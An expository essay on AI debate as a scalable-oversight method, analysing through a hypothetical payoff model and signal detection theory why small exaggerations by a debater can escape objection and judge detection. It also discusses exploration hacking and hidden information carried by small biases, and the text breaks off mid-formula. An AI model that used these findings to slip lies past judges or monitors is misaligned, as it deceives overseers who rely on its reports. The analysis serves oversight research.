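# Judge error and small lies in AI debate

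## How an opponent in debate is meant to correct lies

AI debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers a supervisor cannot check directly. Two models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the model the judge declares the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a limit of ordinary training from human feedback. A person can reward good answers only if she can recognise them, and some answers contain flaws too subtle for her to find. A second model can look for those flaws for her. Since that model may be wrong or lie about a flaw, the first model gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the judge knows enough to decide.

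Researchers now consider debate one technique for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Much of its appeal comes from the claim that if a model starts to lie, an opponent rewarded for exposing lies should point this out, so that the model loses reward and returns to honesty. This is easy to believe for outright fabrications but harder for slight exaggerations, because the opponent may not find them worth objecting to and the judge may be unable to tell that an objection is right.

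### The debate game

In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense (the game is zero-sum), so each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

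Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska. Her opponent, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of dispute rather than list every consideration for and against each place, and a debater that switches to a new answer halfway loses.

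Unlike lawyers, the debaters don't have to defend an assigned side, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. The judge follows a plain instruction, for example to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The zero-sum reward guards against collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because the judge has no independent way to test honesty and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

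The proposed training method is self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, as Go programs learn by playing themselves. The copy is as strong as the original, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. After training, the user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate, so any honesty the method adds to that answer must come from the wins and losses during training.

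### Why a liar is supposed to lose

The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. An *honest equilibrium* is one in which both debaters tell the truth and neither can win more often by lying. The researchers also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, and remain stable around it.

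One of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows the mechanism in a simple form. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes in an enormous range. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until only one number is left, which takes about n rounds for a range of 2ⁿ numbers. The judge then tests that number. Alice loses whether her total was off by one or by a billion, because each halving leaves a false count for Bob to point to and the judge makes no mistakes in the final test.

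Irving and colleagues use arguments of this type to show that perfect debaters can lead a judge limited to quick computations to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. They present the result only as an analogy. The proof assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and that the judge always evaluates the final step correctly, and neither assumption holds for a debate in ordinary language.

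"AI safety via debate" tested its claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in one experiment. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits with 59.4% accuracy from six random pixels. An honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit in advance, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This supports the claim for large lies, but the experiment did not test small ones, because the liar had to defend an entirely wrong digit and could not misreport a pixel.

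### The basin of attraction

A debater that begins to lie is meant to lose reward, which pushes it back towards honesty. This push is the *restoring force*. The model's current behaviour is like the position of a marble in a bowl, where the bottom is the honest equilibrium and the slope at each point is the strength of the restoring force. The marble rolls back if it is pushed part of the way up the side, but not if it is pushed over the rim. The starting points from which it ends up at the bottom form the bottom's *basin of attraction*. If the bowl had steep walls and a wide flat floor, the marble would roll down from any height but could stop anywhere on the floor, just as a debate with no restoring force near honesty could correct large lies and still leave small ones.

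*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) applied the idea to AI systems that help their overseers correct them. An agent with only a rough grasp of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would want it to understand them better, which is why many imperfect starting points lead to the same good outcome. In debate, the pressure to correct a lie comes from an opponent that benefits from exposing it, so correction does not depend on the liar's goodwill.

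One criticism of Christiano's picture still applies here. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that repeated correction removes the flaws people can detect and then stalls, with the main problems still in place. A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) also remarked that a basin can be thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. For example, correction might reliably bring a debater back from inventing sources but not stop it from drifting in how it rounds its results.

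### From the lie to the lost reward

Suppose a user asks what a trial of a school tutoring programme found. The trial report gives an average gain of 4 points on a test, with a range of uncertainty from 0.5 to 7.5. Alice writes in her research summary that tutoring reliably raises scores by about 5 points. She has raised the figure slightly and left out the uncertainty. *Lie size*, written s, runs from 0 for a true statement to 1 for a lie that the judge nearly always recognises once someone points it out. Alice's sentence is near 0 on this scale, while a claimed gain of 40 points would be near 1. Bob has also read the report, but the judge has not studied it. Bob may raise an *objection*, which is a claim that this particular statement is false.

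Training penalizes Alice for the exaggeration only if several things happen. She must make the statement in a training debate. Bob must notice that it is inaccurate, decide to object, and have room to explain why. The judge must uphold the objection, and the ruling must change the reward. If any of these steps fails, training gives her no incentive to be honest here.

An opponent can notice a lie most easily when it is deliberate. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces a statement. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover "if not to refute". But if Alice's 5 comes from a careless reading, Bob may misread the report in the same way, because he is a copy of the same model. In longer arguments, a flaw can also be too hard for either debater to locate.

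Even if Bob notices a lie, he may keep quiet, since objecting leaves him fewer statements for his own summary. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying possibility called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain well-rewarded moves during training, such as counterarguments it does not want humans to know about, so that training never reinforces them.

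The two parts of Alice's exaggeration take different amounts of space to correct. Bob can quote the figure 4 in one line, but to show that "reliably" is wrong, he has to explain what a range reaching down to 0.5 implies, and Alice then gets to answer. Extra turns seem to matter most when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study that trained language models through debate, a deliberately weakened judge performed better with three turns than with two, and better with two than with one.

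The judge's ruling helps correct lies only to the extent that it separates true statements from false ones. If the judge would uphold Bob's objection just as often against an accurate summary, Alice would be no better off being accurate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes the extreme case, in which a dishonest debater can keep arguing forever and a human judge therefore has no way to distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

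Even if the judge accepts an objection, the reward may not change. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent exposes a single flaw, but they acknowledge that judges may find this rule unintuitive and still believe a debater's convincing point after the opponent has refuted a weaker one. In the tutoring case, the judge might accept that the gain was 4 points but still give Alice the win because her summary was clearer than Bob's, and training would then reward her exaggeration as well as her clarity.

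Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose Bob notices such exaggerations 80% of the time, objects to half of those he notices, explains the problem clearly in 70% of his objections, persuades the judge in 60% of those, and wins the debate as a result in half of the remaining cases. Alice's exaggeration then loses her the debate about 8% of the time, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

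### Close to the equilibrium but not at it

An honest equilibrium requires only that neither debater can win more often by lying, so a lie may win just as often as the truth. If "about 5 points" wins exactly as often as the true figure of 4, two honest debaters are still in equilibrium, but neither has an incentive to stay honest.

Irving and colleagues were unsure how debaters would behave when they play almost optimally, which matters because no practical system plays optimally. They hoped that such debaters would still try to be honest, and would sometimes miss an argument without intending to mislead, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They wrote that behaviour near the equilibrium depends critically on the judge, and in particular on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with seeing a flaw exposed. Alice has a reason to write 5 if the judge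 mostly rewards the more impressive summary, and Bob has a reason to catch her if the judge mostly rewards exposed flaws.

They treated this separately from the question of whether training can find near-optimal play at all. On that question, one of their worries was a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the method, Amodei and Irving concede that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

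*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the equilibrium with a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The best earlier protocol for the same class of problems guaranteed only that Bob had a winning reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, and that reply could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies make training more stable, which is plausible, since Bob can follow one fixed recipe. However, their model represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box whose answers the proof takes as given, so the theorem treats a judge who confuses 4 points with 5 and a judge who does not as two different oracles.

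Another protocol, debate with cross-examination, tolerates errors below a fixed size by design. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version in which Alice states a probability at every step of a long computation, and Bob may stop the debate to dispute one. The judge then estimates the disputed probability by sampling and rules against Alice only if her figure is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d is about 150 times K, a constant that measures how strongly the final answer reacts to changes in the judgments it depends on. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, and Bob loses if he disputes a smaller error, sampling noise aside. Biases this small need not harm the verdict, but Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use them to convey information about an unrelated question, and that the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the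 number of rounds.

Buhl and colleagues tried to set out what would have to be true for near-equilibrium play to be good enough. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. One of its main claims is that the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases at any approximate equilibrium. A finished argument would need evidence that training converges, that the judge's systematic errors are small, and that slight errors in the inputs do not overturn the conclusion. They give no evidence for the last requirement, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Their bound on errors also covers only wrong answers. They grant in a footnote that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Alice's summary would have been misleading in this way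 if she had reported the correct 4 points but left out the uncertainty.

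## When a small lie raises the chance of winning

In an early mathematical treatment of debate, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) let debaters choose which facts to reveal but not misstate them. They argue that nobody gains by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. That reasoning holds for lies the judge always recognises. But the judge may well let Alice's "about 5 points" pass, and Bob, who knows this, may decide that objecting isn't worth the risk.

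The model below drops their assumption. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are hypothetical.

### The model

Alice makes one statement with lie size s. Bob knows how large the lie is, which is generous to debate, and he either objects or stays silent. There are three possible outcomes:

- Bob stays silent, and Alice wins with probability 1/2 + g(s). The function g is the advantage she gets from exaggerating, and it is zero for a true statement.
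- Bob objects and the judge upholds the objection. Bob wins.
- Bob objects and the judge rejects the objection. Bob's chance of winning falls to 1/2 − c, because he has used up space and credibility.

The judge upholds an objection with probability d(s), the detection rate. For a true statement this is the false-alarm rate α, so d(0) = α.

If Bob stays silent, he wins with probability 1/2 − g(s). If he objects, he wins with probability d(s) + (1 − d(s))(1/2 − c). Objecting pays when the second figure is larger than the first, which simplifies to

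d(s) > (c − g(s)) / (1/2 + c).

With c = 0.1 and a very small lie, the right-hand side is about 0.1/0.6, or one in six. Bob should therefore object even if he expects the judge to reject his objection most of the time, because a successful objection wins him the debate and a failed one lowers his chance of winning by only 10 percentage points. The threshold falls as the lie grows, because a larger lie gives Alice a larger advantage and leaves Bob with less to lose.

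*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring system that leads to a similar condition. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing refutation and loses 2 if the opponent then refutes it convincingly. Objecting to a lie is therefore worthwhile only if success is more than twice as probable as a successful dishonest rebuttal, a much stricter requirement than one in six. The essay also concludes that a debater can lie freely if lies are hard to refute and opponents therefore mostly don't try.

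### A judge who seldom upholds a false objection

Suppose c = 0.1, Alice's advantage grows in proportion to the lie (g = 0.06s), and d = 0.05 + 0.9s². This judge upholds 5% of objections to true statements and 95% of those to the most blatant lies. The lie's size is squared in d because slight discrepancies are harder to recognise, so a lie of size 0.1 raises the rate of upheld objections only from 5% to 5.9%.

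Bob is indifferent between objecting and staying silent where

0.6 × (0.05 + 0.9s²) = 0.1 − 0.06s,

or 0.54s² + 0.06s − 0.07 = 0. The positive solution is s ≈ 0.31. Below that size Bob says nothing, and each slightly larger lie wins Alice slightly more debates. At 0.31 she wins 51.9% of the time, 1.9 percentage points more than if she were honest. The judge would uphold an objection to this lie less than one time in seven.

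Bob objects when s is above 0.31, and Alice's chance of winning becomes (1 − d) × 0.6, which falls as the lie grows. It stays above 50% until s reaches about 0.36, because a rejected objection raises her chance to 60%. The *dead zone*, the range of lie sizes for which lying doesn't lower the liar's chance of winning, runs from 0 to about 0.36. Bob doesn't object over most of this range, and between 0.31 and 0.36 the judge upholds too few of his objections to bring Alice's chance below 50%.

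Training rewards whatever wins more often, so it pulls Alice towards an exaggeration of 0.31. If she starts at 0.1, she wins more often by exaggerating more, and if she starts at 0.5, where she wins only 43.5% of debates, she wins more often by exaggerating less. Training still reduces large lies, but it no longer brings her all the way back to honesty.

In *Writeup*, a report on debates between people about physics problems at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the same pressure as a benefit. They reasoned that if an honest debater can force attention onto the flawed part of an argument, the dishonest debater has to make only claims that look plausible up close. They expected this to make wrong answers much harder to defend, and it may. In the model, scrutiny also makes the lies smaller, but only until Bob finds the remaining lie too small to challenge.

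Win rates in self-play would not reveal the problem, because Bob has the same incentive to exaggerate when he writes his own summary. If both debaters exaggerate by 0.31 and neither objects, their advantages cancel and each wins half the time, as two honest debaters would.

An ordinary test of the judge would not reveal the dead zone either. If the test mixed true statements with blatant lies, this judge would rule correctly on 95% of objections. To find the dead zone, a tester would have to use lies of the size that trained debaters tell.

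The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs a protocol with an honest equilibrium. This protocol has none, because a lie of 0.31 gives Alice a better chance of winning than the truth does. Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes this worse. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, any lie between 0 and 0.36 is close enough to Alice's best play. She might also tell such a lie in every summary she writes. Whether the system then meets Buhl and colleagues' limit on the fraction of cases with mistakes depends entirely on whether a lie of 0.31 counts as a mistake.

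### A judge who upholds false objections more often

A noisier judge has the same c and g but d = 0.2 + 0.75s². It upholds one in five objections to true statements but still recognises 95% of the most blatant lies.

One in five is more than one in six, so objecting now raises Bob's chance of winning even when Alice has told the truth, and he objects to everything. An honest Alice wins 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. A lie of 0.31, her best choice before, now lowers her chance of winning by 4.3 percentage points. Honesty is her best strategy, but the incentive is weak, because a lie of 0.05 lowers her chance by only 0.11 points.

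That calculation assumes that Alice loses what she gained by exaggerating if the judge rejects Bob's objection. It is at least as plausible that she keeps it. If Bob attacks "about 5 points" and the judge rejects the attack, the judge still has the inflated figure in mind and may trust it more than before. If Alice keeps the gain, she wins with probability (1 − d) × (0.6 + g). This is highest at s ≈ 0.053, where it is 0.13 points higher than with honesty, and any lie up to about 0.1 does at least as well as honesty.

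| Lie size | Careful judge | Noisier judge, gain lost after a rejected objection | Noisier judge, gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.05 | 50.3% | 47.9% | 48.1% |
| 0.1 | 50.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| 0.309 | 51.9% | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 0.36 | 50.0% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.5 | 43.5% | 36.8% | 38.6% |

*Alice's chance of winning when Bob responds in the way that suits him best.*

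Lies are smaller with the worse judge, even though its discrimination, J(s) = d(s) − α, is lower at every lie size (0.75s² against 0.9s²). This is because its false alarms give Bob a reason to test every statement. But Bob is now the dishonest one. Whenever he objects to a true statement he is making a false claim, and he wins the debate with it one time in five. Something similar happened in the preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Without a word limit, the model playing Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all questions, because the judge was biased towards longer text.

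### What happens close to honesty

The two judges lead to different resting points because Bob treats the smallest lies differently under each judge. When he stays silent about them, the shape of the detection curve near zero has no effect on Alice. She keeps whatever she gains, so even a tiny advantage draws her away from honesty.

When Bob tests everything and Alice's gain survives a rejected objection, the outcome depends on how fast the gain and the detection rate rise from zero. Write g′(0) and d′(0) for those two slopes. Moving slightly away from the truth raises Alice's chance of winning if

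(1 − α) × g′(0) > (1/2 + c) × d′(0).

The left side is what she gains in the debates where the judge rejects Bob's objection. The right side is what she loses because the judge upholds more of his objections. For the noisier judge, the left side is 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, and the right side is zero because a curve in s² has zero slope at s = 0. The resting point is therefore no longer honesty, and the same would be true for any positive slope of g.

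If detection instead rises in proportion to s, small lies may never raise the chance of winning. With these numbers a slope of 0.08 is enough to prevent it, so a lie of size 0.1 would have to raise the judge's chance of upholding the objection by 0.8 percentage points. This requires little of the judge, so detection that starts out flat is much more damaging than detection that is low in general.

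But a steeper curve helps only if Bob objects. Suppose the careful judge's detection rate becomes d = 0.05 + 0.9s, which rises steeply from the start. Bob still ignores lies below 0.12, because an objection to a smaller lie succeeds too rarely to be worth making.

If the detection rate changes smoothly with the size of the lie, the judge treats a very small lie almost the same as the truth, so Bob has nearly the same incentive to object to either. If he gains by objecting to the smallest lies, he also gains, or comes close to gaining, by objecting to true statements, but if he clearly loses by objecting to true statements, he won't object to small lies either. In theory, a designer could set c so that Bob is exactly indifferent about objecting to true statements (c ≈ 0.026 for a false-alarm rate of 5%), but a slight change in the judge would end that indifference.

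The oracle in Li and colleagues' protocol avoids the dilemma because it returns an exact yes or no. In this model's terms, the detection rate jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a statement becomes false. Bob can then object to every lie without objecting to any true statement, so the dead zone disappears.

### Which assumptions carry the result

If exaggerating gives no advantage (g = 0), Alice has no reason to lie. With the careful judge, Bob would object only to lies above 0.36, and smaller lies would win exactly as often as honesty. Kovařík and Carey proved a related result for a game in which the debaters answer a question with a number between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing a limited number of true facts. The judge forms an estimate from these facts. Each debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate.

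They found that the optimal answers fill an interval. Its ends are the estimates the judge reaches when the last speaker argues for a low number and when the last speaker argues for a high one. All answers inside the interval do equally well on average, like positions on the flat floor of the bowl in the marble comparison. An answer outside it lowers the debater's average payoff by half the answer's distance from the nearest end. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, answering 0.4 or 0.6 gives the same average payoff, but answering 0.8 lowers it by 0.1.

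Their judge reasons correctly from the evidence, so the flat floor comes from the limit on how many facts it can consider, not from judge error. This makes the result more worrying, since a better judge would not remove the interval. On one type of question, where each unrevealed fact could reverse the answer, the judge swings back and forth until the end and the interval can cover every possible answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a simple check. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from rewarding the truth. But this check would miss the dead zone in the model above, because speaking order plays no part in that model.

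When exaggerating gives a debater an advantage, a small lie raises the chance of winning instead of leaving it roughly unchanged. The exact size of the advantage matters less than one might expect, as the following variations on the careful judge show.

| Change | Size at which Bob starts to object | Alice's gain at that size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 1.9 points |
| Half the advantage (g = 0.03s) | 0.33 | 1.0 points |
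| A failed objection costs half as much (c = 0.05) | 0.16 | 1.0 points |
| Detection rises in proportion (d = 0.05 + 0.9s) | 0.12 | 0.7 points |
| Alice keeps her gain after a rejected objection | 0.35 | 2.1 points |
| A successful objection wins only 80% of the time | 0.40 | 2.4 points |

Halving the advantage makes the resting lie slightly larger, because the lie harms Bob less, so he has less reason to correct it. The penalty for a failed objection and the shape of the detection curve affect its size far more. If objecting carries no penalty, Bob challenges every statement, and Alice's best lie drops to about 0.06 if she keeps her gain after a rejected objection and to zero if she doesn't.

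The model's assumption that a successful objection wins the debate outright is probably too optimistic. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study in which debaters argued over questions about stories, did not instruct judges to penalise exposed lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters also make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether someone has lied. These are good reasons, but leniency also protects small lies, which look most like honest mistakes. In at least one debate, the debater assigned to be honest lied on purpose, believing that this would help. Some honest debaters also lost because of a false alarm, in which the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one was lying.

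The rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019 come closer to the assumption. If a debater contests an objection, the rest of the debate can be limited to that objection, and whoever wins that argument wins the game. If the debater concedes instead, the objection becomes part of its argument and the debate continues. A debater could therefore exaggerate, then concede if the opponent notices. It would lose only what the exaggeration had added, unless the judge held the concession against it.

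Another of their rules could increase the advantage of an unchallenged lie. When a debate stops before reaching its maximum depth, the judge should assume that there is no obvious valid objection to the remaining claims. This is sensible if debaters raise every objection they expect to win. But in the model, Bob stays silent whenever an objection is too unlikely to succeed to be worth making, so his silence about "about 5 points" is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

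### Win-or-lose and graded scores

So far both debaters have started with an even chance of winning. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a player who is behind has different incentives. In Go, such a player often starts a large, risky fight. This worsens the expected final score but raises the chance of a surprise win, and losing by thirty points is no worse than losing by three. They expected the same behavior in debate under win-or-lose scoring. A losing debater might search for a subtle argument with a small chance of proving decisive, which would be useful, or it might gamble on a lie.

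Suppose the judge privately rates Alice's performance from −1 to 1, and she wins if the rating is above zero. If she stays honest, her rating will be −0.2 and she will lose. A bold exaggeration has a 30% chance of raising the rating to 0.1 and a 70% chance of lowering it to −0.6. Under win-or-lose scoring, exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 0 to 30%. If her reward is the rating itself, exaggerating lowers her expected reward from −0.2 to −0.39, so she does better to stay honest.

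The same effect enlarges the dead zone. If Alice starts with a 20% chance of winning instead of 50%, still with the careful judge, a successful objection can take only 20 points from her. It is also worth less to Bob, who would probably have won anyway, so he starts to object only when a lie reaches 0.46. Alice's best lie is that size, and it raises her chance of winning by 2.8 points. Lies up to about 0.56 don't lower her chance of winning.

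Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of that score. A move that increases the variance of a debater's score but lowers its average would then reduce the debater's expected reward. They acknowledged that this requires more information from the judge. Elsewhere in the paper, they said it was unclear how to ask people for such scores.

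Graded scores would not remove the dead zone, because an exaggeration that nobody challenges raises the average score as well as the chance of winning. They could even enlarge it, because a careful judge will probably deduct little for a small lie, which gives Bob little reason to expose it. If the reward for a successful objection rises in proportion to the size of the lie, from nothing extra at s = 0 to the full win at s = 1, the careful judge's threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.44. Graded scores discourage desperate gambles, but deterring small lies requires a penalty large enough to make objecting worthwhile.

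*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring each statement separately and adding up the points, so that a debater who has lied has no reason to keep defending the lie in the hope of a late win. The penalty for a refuted statement has to exceed the reward for making it, because the debate may end before the opponent can reply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the debate ends after each statement, and the opponent always refutes a dishonest rebuttal if it continues. A dishonest rebuttal that earns 1 point and loses 1 when refuted then gains 0.2 points on average. With a 2-point penalty it loses 0.6 on average, so conceding is better. But the larger penalty also deters debaters from raising honest objections that the judge might misunderstand, and the proposal's author later conceded that the argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring was weak.

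A reward can be fractional without being a graded score in this sense. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge votes eight times on each debate and the reward is the share of votes, so a debater who receives six votes gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. Averaging makes the reward less noisy, but a debater's expected reward is still its chance of winning a single vote. A small lie that sways one vote in fifty therefore raises the expected reward as much as it would if the judge voted only once.

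Taking the majority instead of the average would make matters worse in the model. Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote among several judges as a possible remedy for human bias. Such a vote reduces random errors when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, but the careful judge is usually wrong about small lies. It upholds an objection to a lie of 0.31 about 14% of the time, and a majority of nine such judges voting independently would uphold it less than 1% of the time. Bob would then object only to lies of about 0.54 or larger, and Alice's best lie would gain her 3.2 points instead of 1.9.

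## Which differences a judge can detect

The payoff model used an assumed detection curve for the judge. Whether a real curve starts flat depends on why the judge makes mistakes. Suppose Bob objects that tutoring raised scores by 4 points, not 5, and the judge rejects his objection.

One explanation is *random error*. The judge skimmed the passage Bob quoted and would have ruled for him on another day. Such errors vary between judgments and average out. The judge may instead have a *threshold*. It follows Bob's point but treats 4 and 5 as the same, however often he raises it. The judge may also lean towards Alice because her summary is longer, or because it already believed that tutoring works well. This is *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction and so doesn't average out.

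A single rejected objection doesn't show whether the judge made a random error, applied a threshold, or was prejudiced. Asking more judges helps against random error but not against a threshold they all share, and it can make a shared prejudice look like a well-founded consensus.

### The psychometric function

Psychologists study such errors by showing people pairs of stimuli, varying the difference between them and recording how often people notice it. They call the resulting curve a *psychometric function*. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026), for example, drivers compared two accelerations, and the probability that they called one stronger rose along an S-shaped curve as the difference grew. The detection rate d(s) is the same kind of curve, with lie size in place of the difference in acceleration.

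The just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that people can reliably detect. The cutoff for "reliably" is a convention, and people usually still do somewhat better than chance below it. For many physical stimuli, the just-noticeable difference is a roughly constant fraction of the starting value, though the fraction grows for very faint stimuli. If numbers in a text worked the same way, a judge would notice a change from 40 to 50 about as easily as a change from 4 to 5.

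*Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), a study of how people perceive the visual elements of charts, measured just-noticeable differences by varying one of two figures by up to 10%. The differences therefore ranged from barely visible to obvious. A test of a debate judge needs lies that cover a similar range.

Signal detection theory explains the S shape. In this theory, the judge forms an impression of how false a statement is. The impression equals the lie size plus random noise, and the judge upholds the objection if the impression exceeds a threshold θ. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

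d(s) = Φ((s − θ) / σ) and α = Φ(−θ / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Here σ measures the random error and θ is the threshold. A systematic error shifts the impression before the judge compares it with θ, for instance downwards whenever the accused summary is the longer one. Lowering θ makes the judge uphold more objections to lies, but also more objections to true statements.

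Some judges are much stricter than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, found that the models' average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1000. The correlations commonly used to select judges did not reveal this, because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score leaves a correlation unchanged. A developer who chose a debate judge this way could get one that ranks lies correctly by size but rejects nearly every objection to a small lie.

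### How noise can expose a small lie

Suppose a judge has a threshold of 1 and no noise. Here s measures only how far a statement departs from the truth. This judge is much more reluctant to uphold objections than either judge in the payoff model, and it never upholds an objection to a lie of size 0.2.

If we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lie crosses the threshold when the noise exceeds 0.8, or 1.6 standard deviations, which happens 5.5% of the time. A true statement crosses it when the noise exceeds 1, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The noise therefore raises discrimination from zero to 3.2 percentage points. With the payoffs used earlier (c = 0.1 and g = 0.06s), Bob would stay silent about every lie below 1 without the noise, but with it he starts to object at about 0.42.

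More noise helps only up to a point. At a standard deviation of 0.9, discrimination for this lie peaks at about 5.4 points, and at a standard deviation of 2 it falls to 3.6 points. The noise also makes the judge miss some lies above the threshold that it would always catch without noise.

The noise has to enter before the judge applies its threshold. If the judge decides first and a computer then reverses a tenth of its verdicts at random, the final verdicts uphold 10% of objections to the lie and 10% of objections to the truth, which is no improvement. Noise can only help a judge act on a difference that it has registered but would otherwise ignore, so it can't help a judge that doesn't understand the trial report and forms the same impression of 4 and 5.

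Moving the threshold has a larger effect. If the noise stays at 0.5 and the threshold drops to 0.1, halfway between the truth and the lie, the judge upholds 57.9% of objections to the lie and 42.1% of objections to the truth. Discrimination is then 15.9 points. But Bob also has a strong incentive to attack accurate statements, since about two in five of those objections succeed.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered correcting for the advantage of speaking first or second in debate, as Go does by giving the second player 6.5 extra points. Such a correction needs smooth scores, but they noted that win-or-lose verdicts could stand in for these if they are noisy enough compared with the advantage being corrected. Verdicts must also be noisy enough to register small lies. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the lie of 0.2 would be eight standard deviations below the threshold,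 and the judge would almost never uphold an objection to it.

### More judges

Measuring a small difference in detection takes many judgments. Suppose a judge upholds 52% of objections to a certain kind of lie and is known to uphold 50% of objections to true statements. The standard error of a rate near one half is about 0.5/√n after n independent judgments. For the 2-point difference to equal two standard errors, 0.5/√n must equal 0.01, so n is 2,500. If the 50% also has to be estimated, each rate needs about 5,000 judgments.

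Studies of language-model judges often have too little data to detect effects of this size. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions, reports that on three of its four tasks, roughly half of the individual measurements could not have detected an effect as small as the one they showed. An earlier version, which tested three judges from one company, found that wording had no meaningful effect on judgments of factuality, but that conclusion did not hold in a larger sample of 24 judges.

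Training adds up rewards over many debates, so a difference of 2 points can still push Alice in the right direction if the reward preserves it, even without establishing that any particular lie loses reward. Whether the reward preserves the difference depends on how the designer combines the judges' votes. The table compares several rules for a panel of nine judges who vote independently, each with threshold 1 and noise of 0.5.

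| Rule | Objections upheld, lie of 0.2 | Objections upheld, true statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5.5% | 2.3% | 3.2 points |
| Average of nine votes | 5.5% | 2.3% | 3.2 points |
| Majority of nine | 0.005% | under 0.0001% | 0.005 points |
| At least one of nine | 39.8% | 18.7% | 21.1 points |

*For the average, the percentages are the expected share of votes to uphold.*

Averaging the nine judges' rulings preserves the difference, but a majority vote almost erases it, because five of the nine almost never make the same rare ruling together. The majority vote is close to the ruling of the original judge without noise, so it removes the smoothing that the noise provided.

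A majority vote doesn't always have this effect. If each judge upholds 52% of objections to the lie and 50% of objections to the truth, a majority of nine upholds about 54.9% and 50%, which more than doubles the difference. Majority voting widens differences between rates near one half and narrows them elsewhere. The rates for small lies will usually be in the range where voting narrows the difference. A judge that upheld half of all objections to tiny lies would have to uphold almost as many objections to true statements, and few designers would accept such a judge.

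If only one vote in nine is needed to uphold an objection, the panel can still detect the small lie, but it also upholds 18.7% of objections to true statements. That is more than the one in six at which Bob gains by objecting to everything.

A single judge can also give a fractional reward if the system uses the probabilities the model assigns to each verdict, not just its final choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that comparing two answers without first writing out a chain of reasoning reduced the most extreme swings when the answers changed places. Skipping this step sometimes increased the average swing, so it is at best a partial remedy.

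The gain from extra votes also depends on where the votes come from. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) works out the error in comparing two AI systems when several judges score them on several questions. In simplified form, the error variance is

(variation across questions) / (number of questions) + (judges' individual leanings) / (number of judges),

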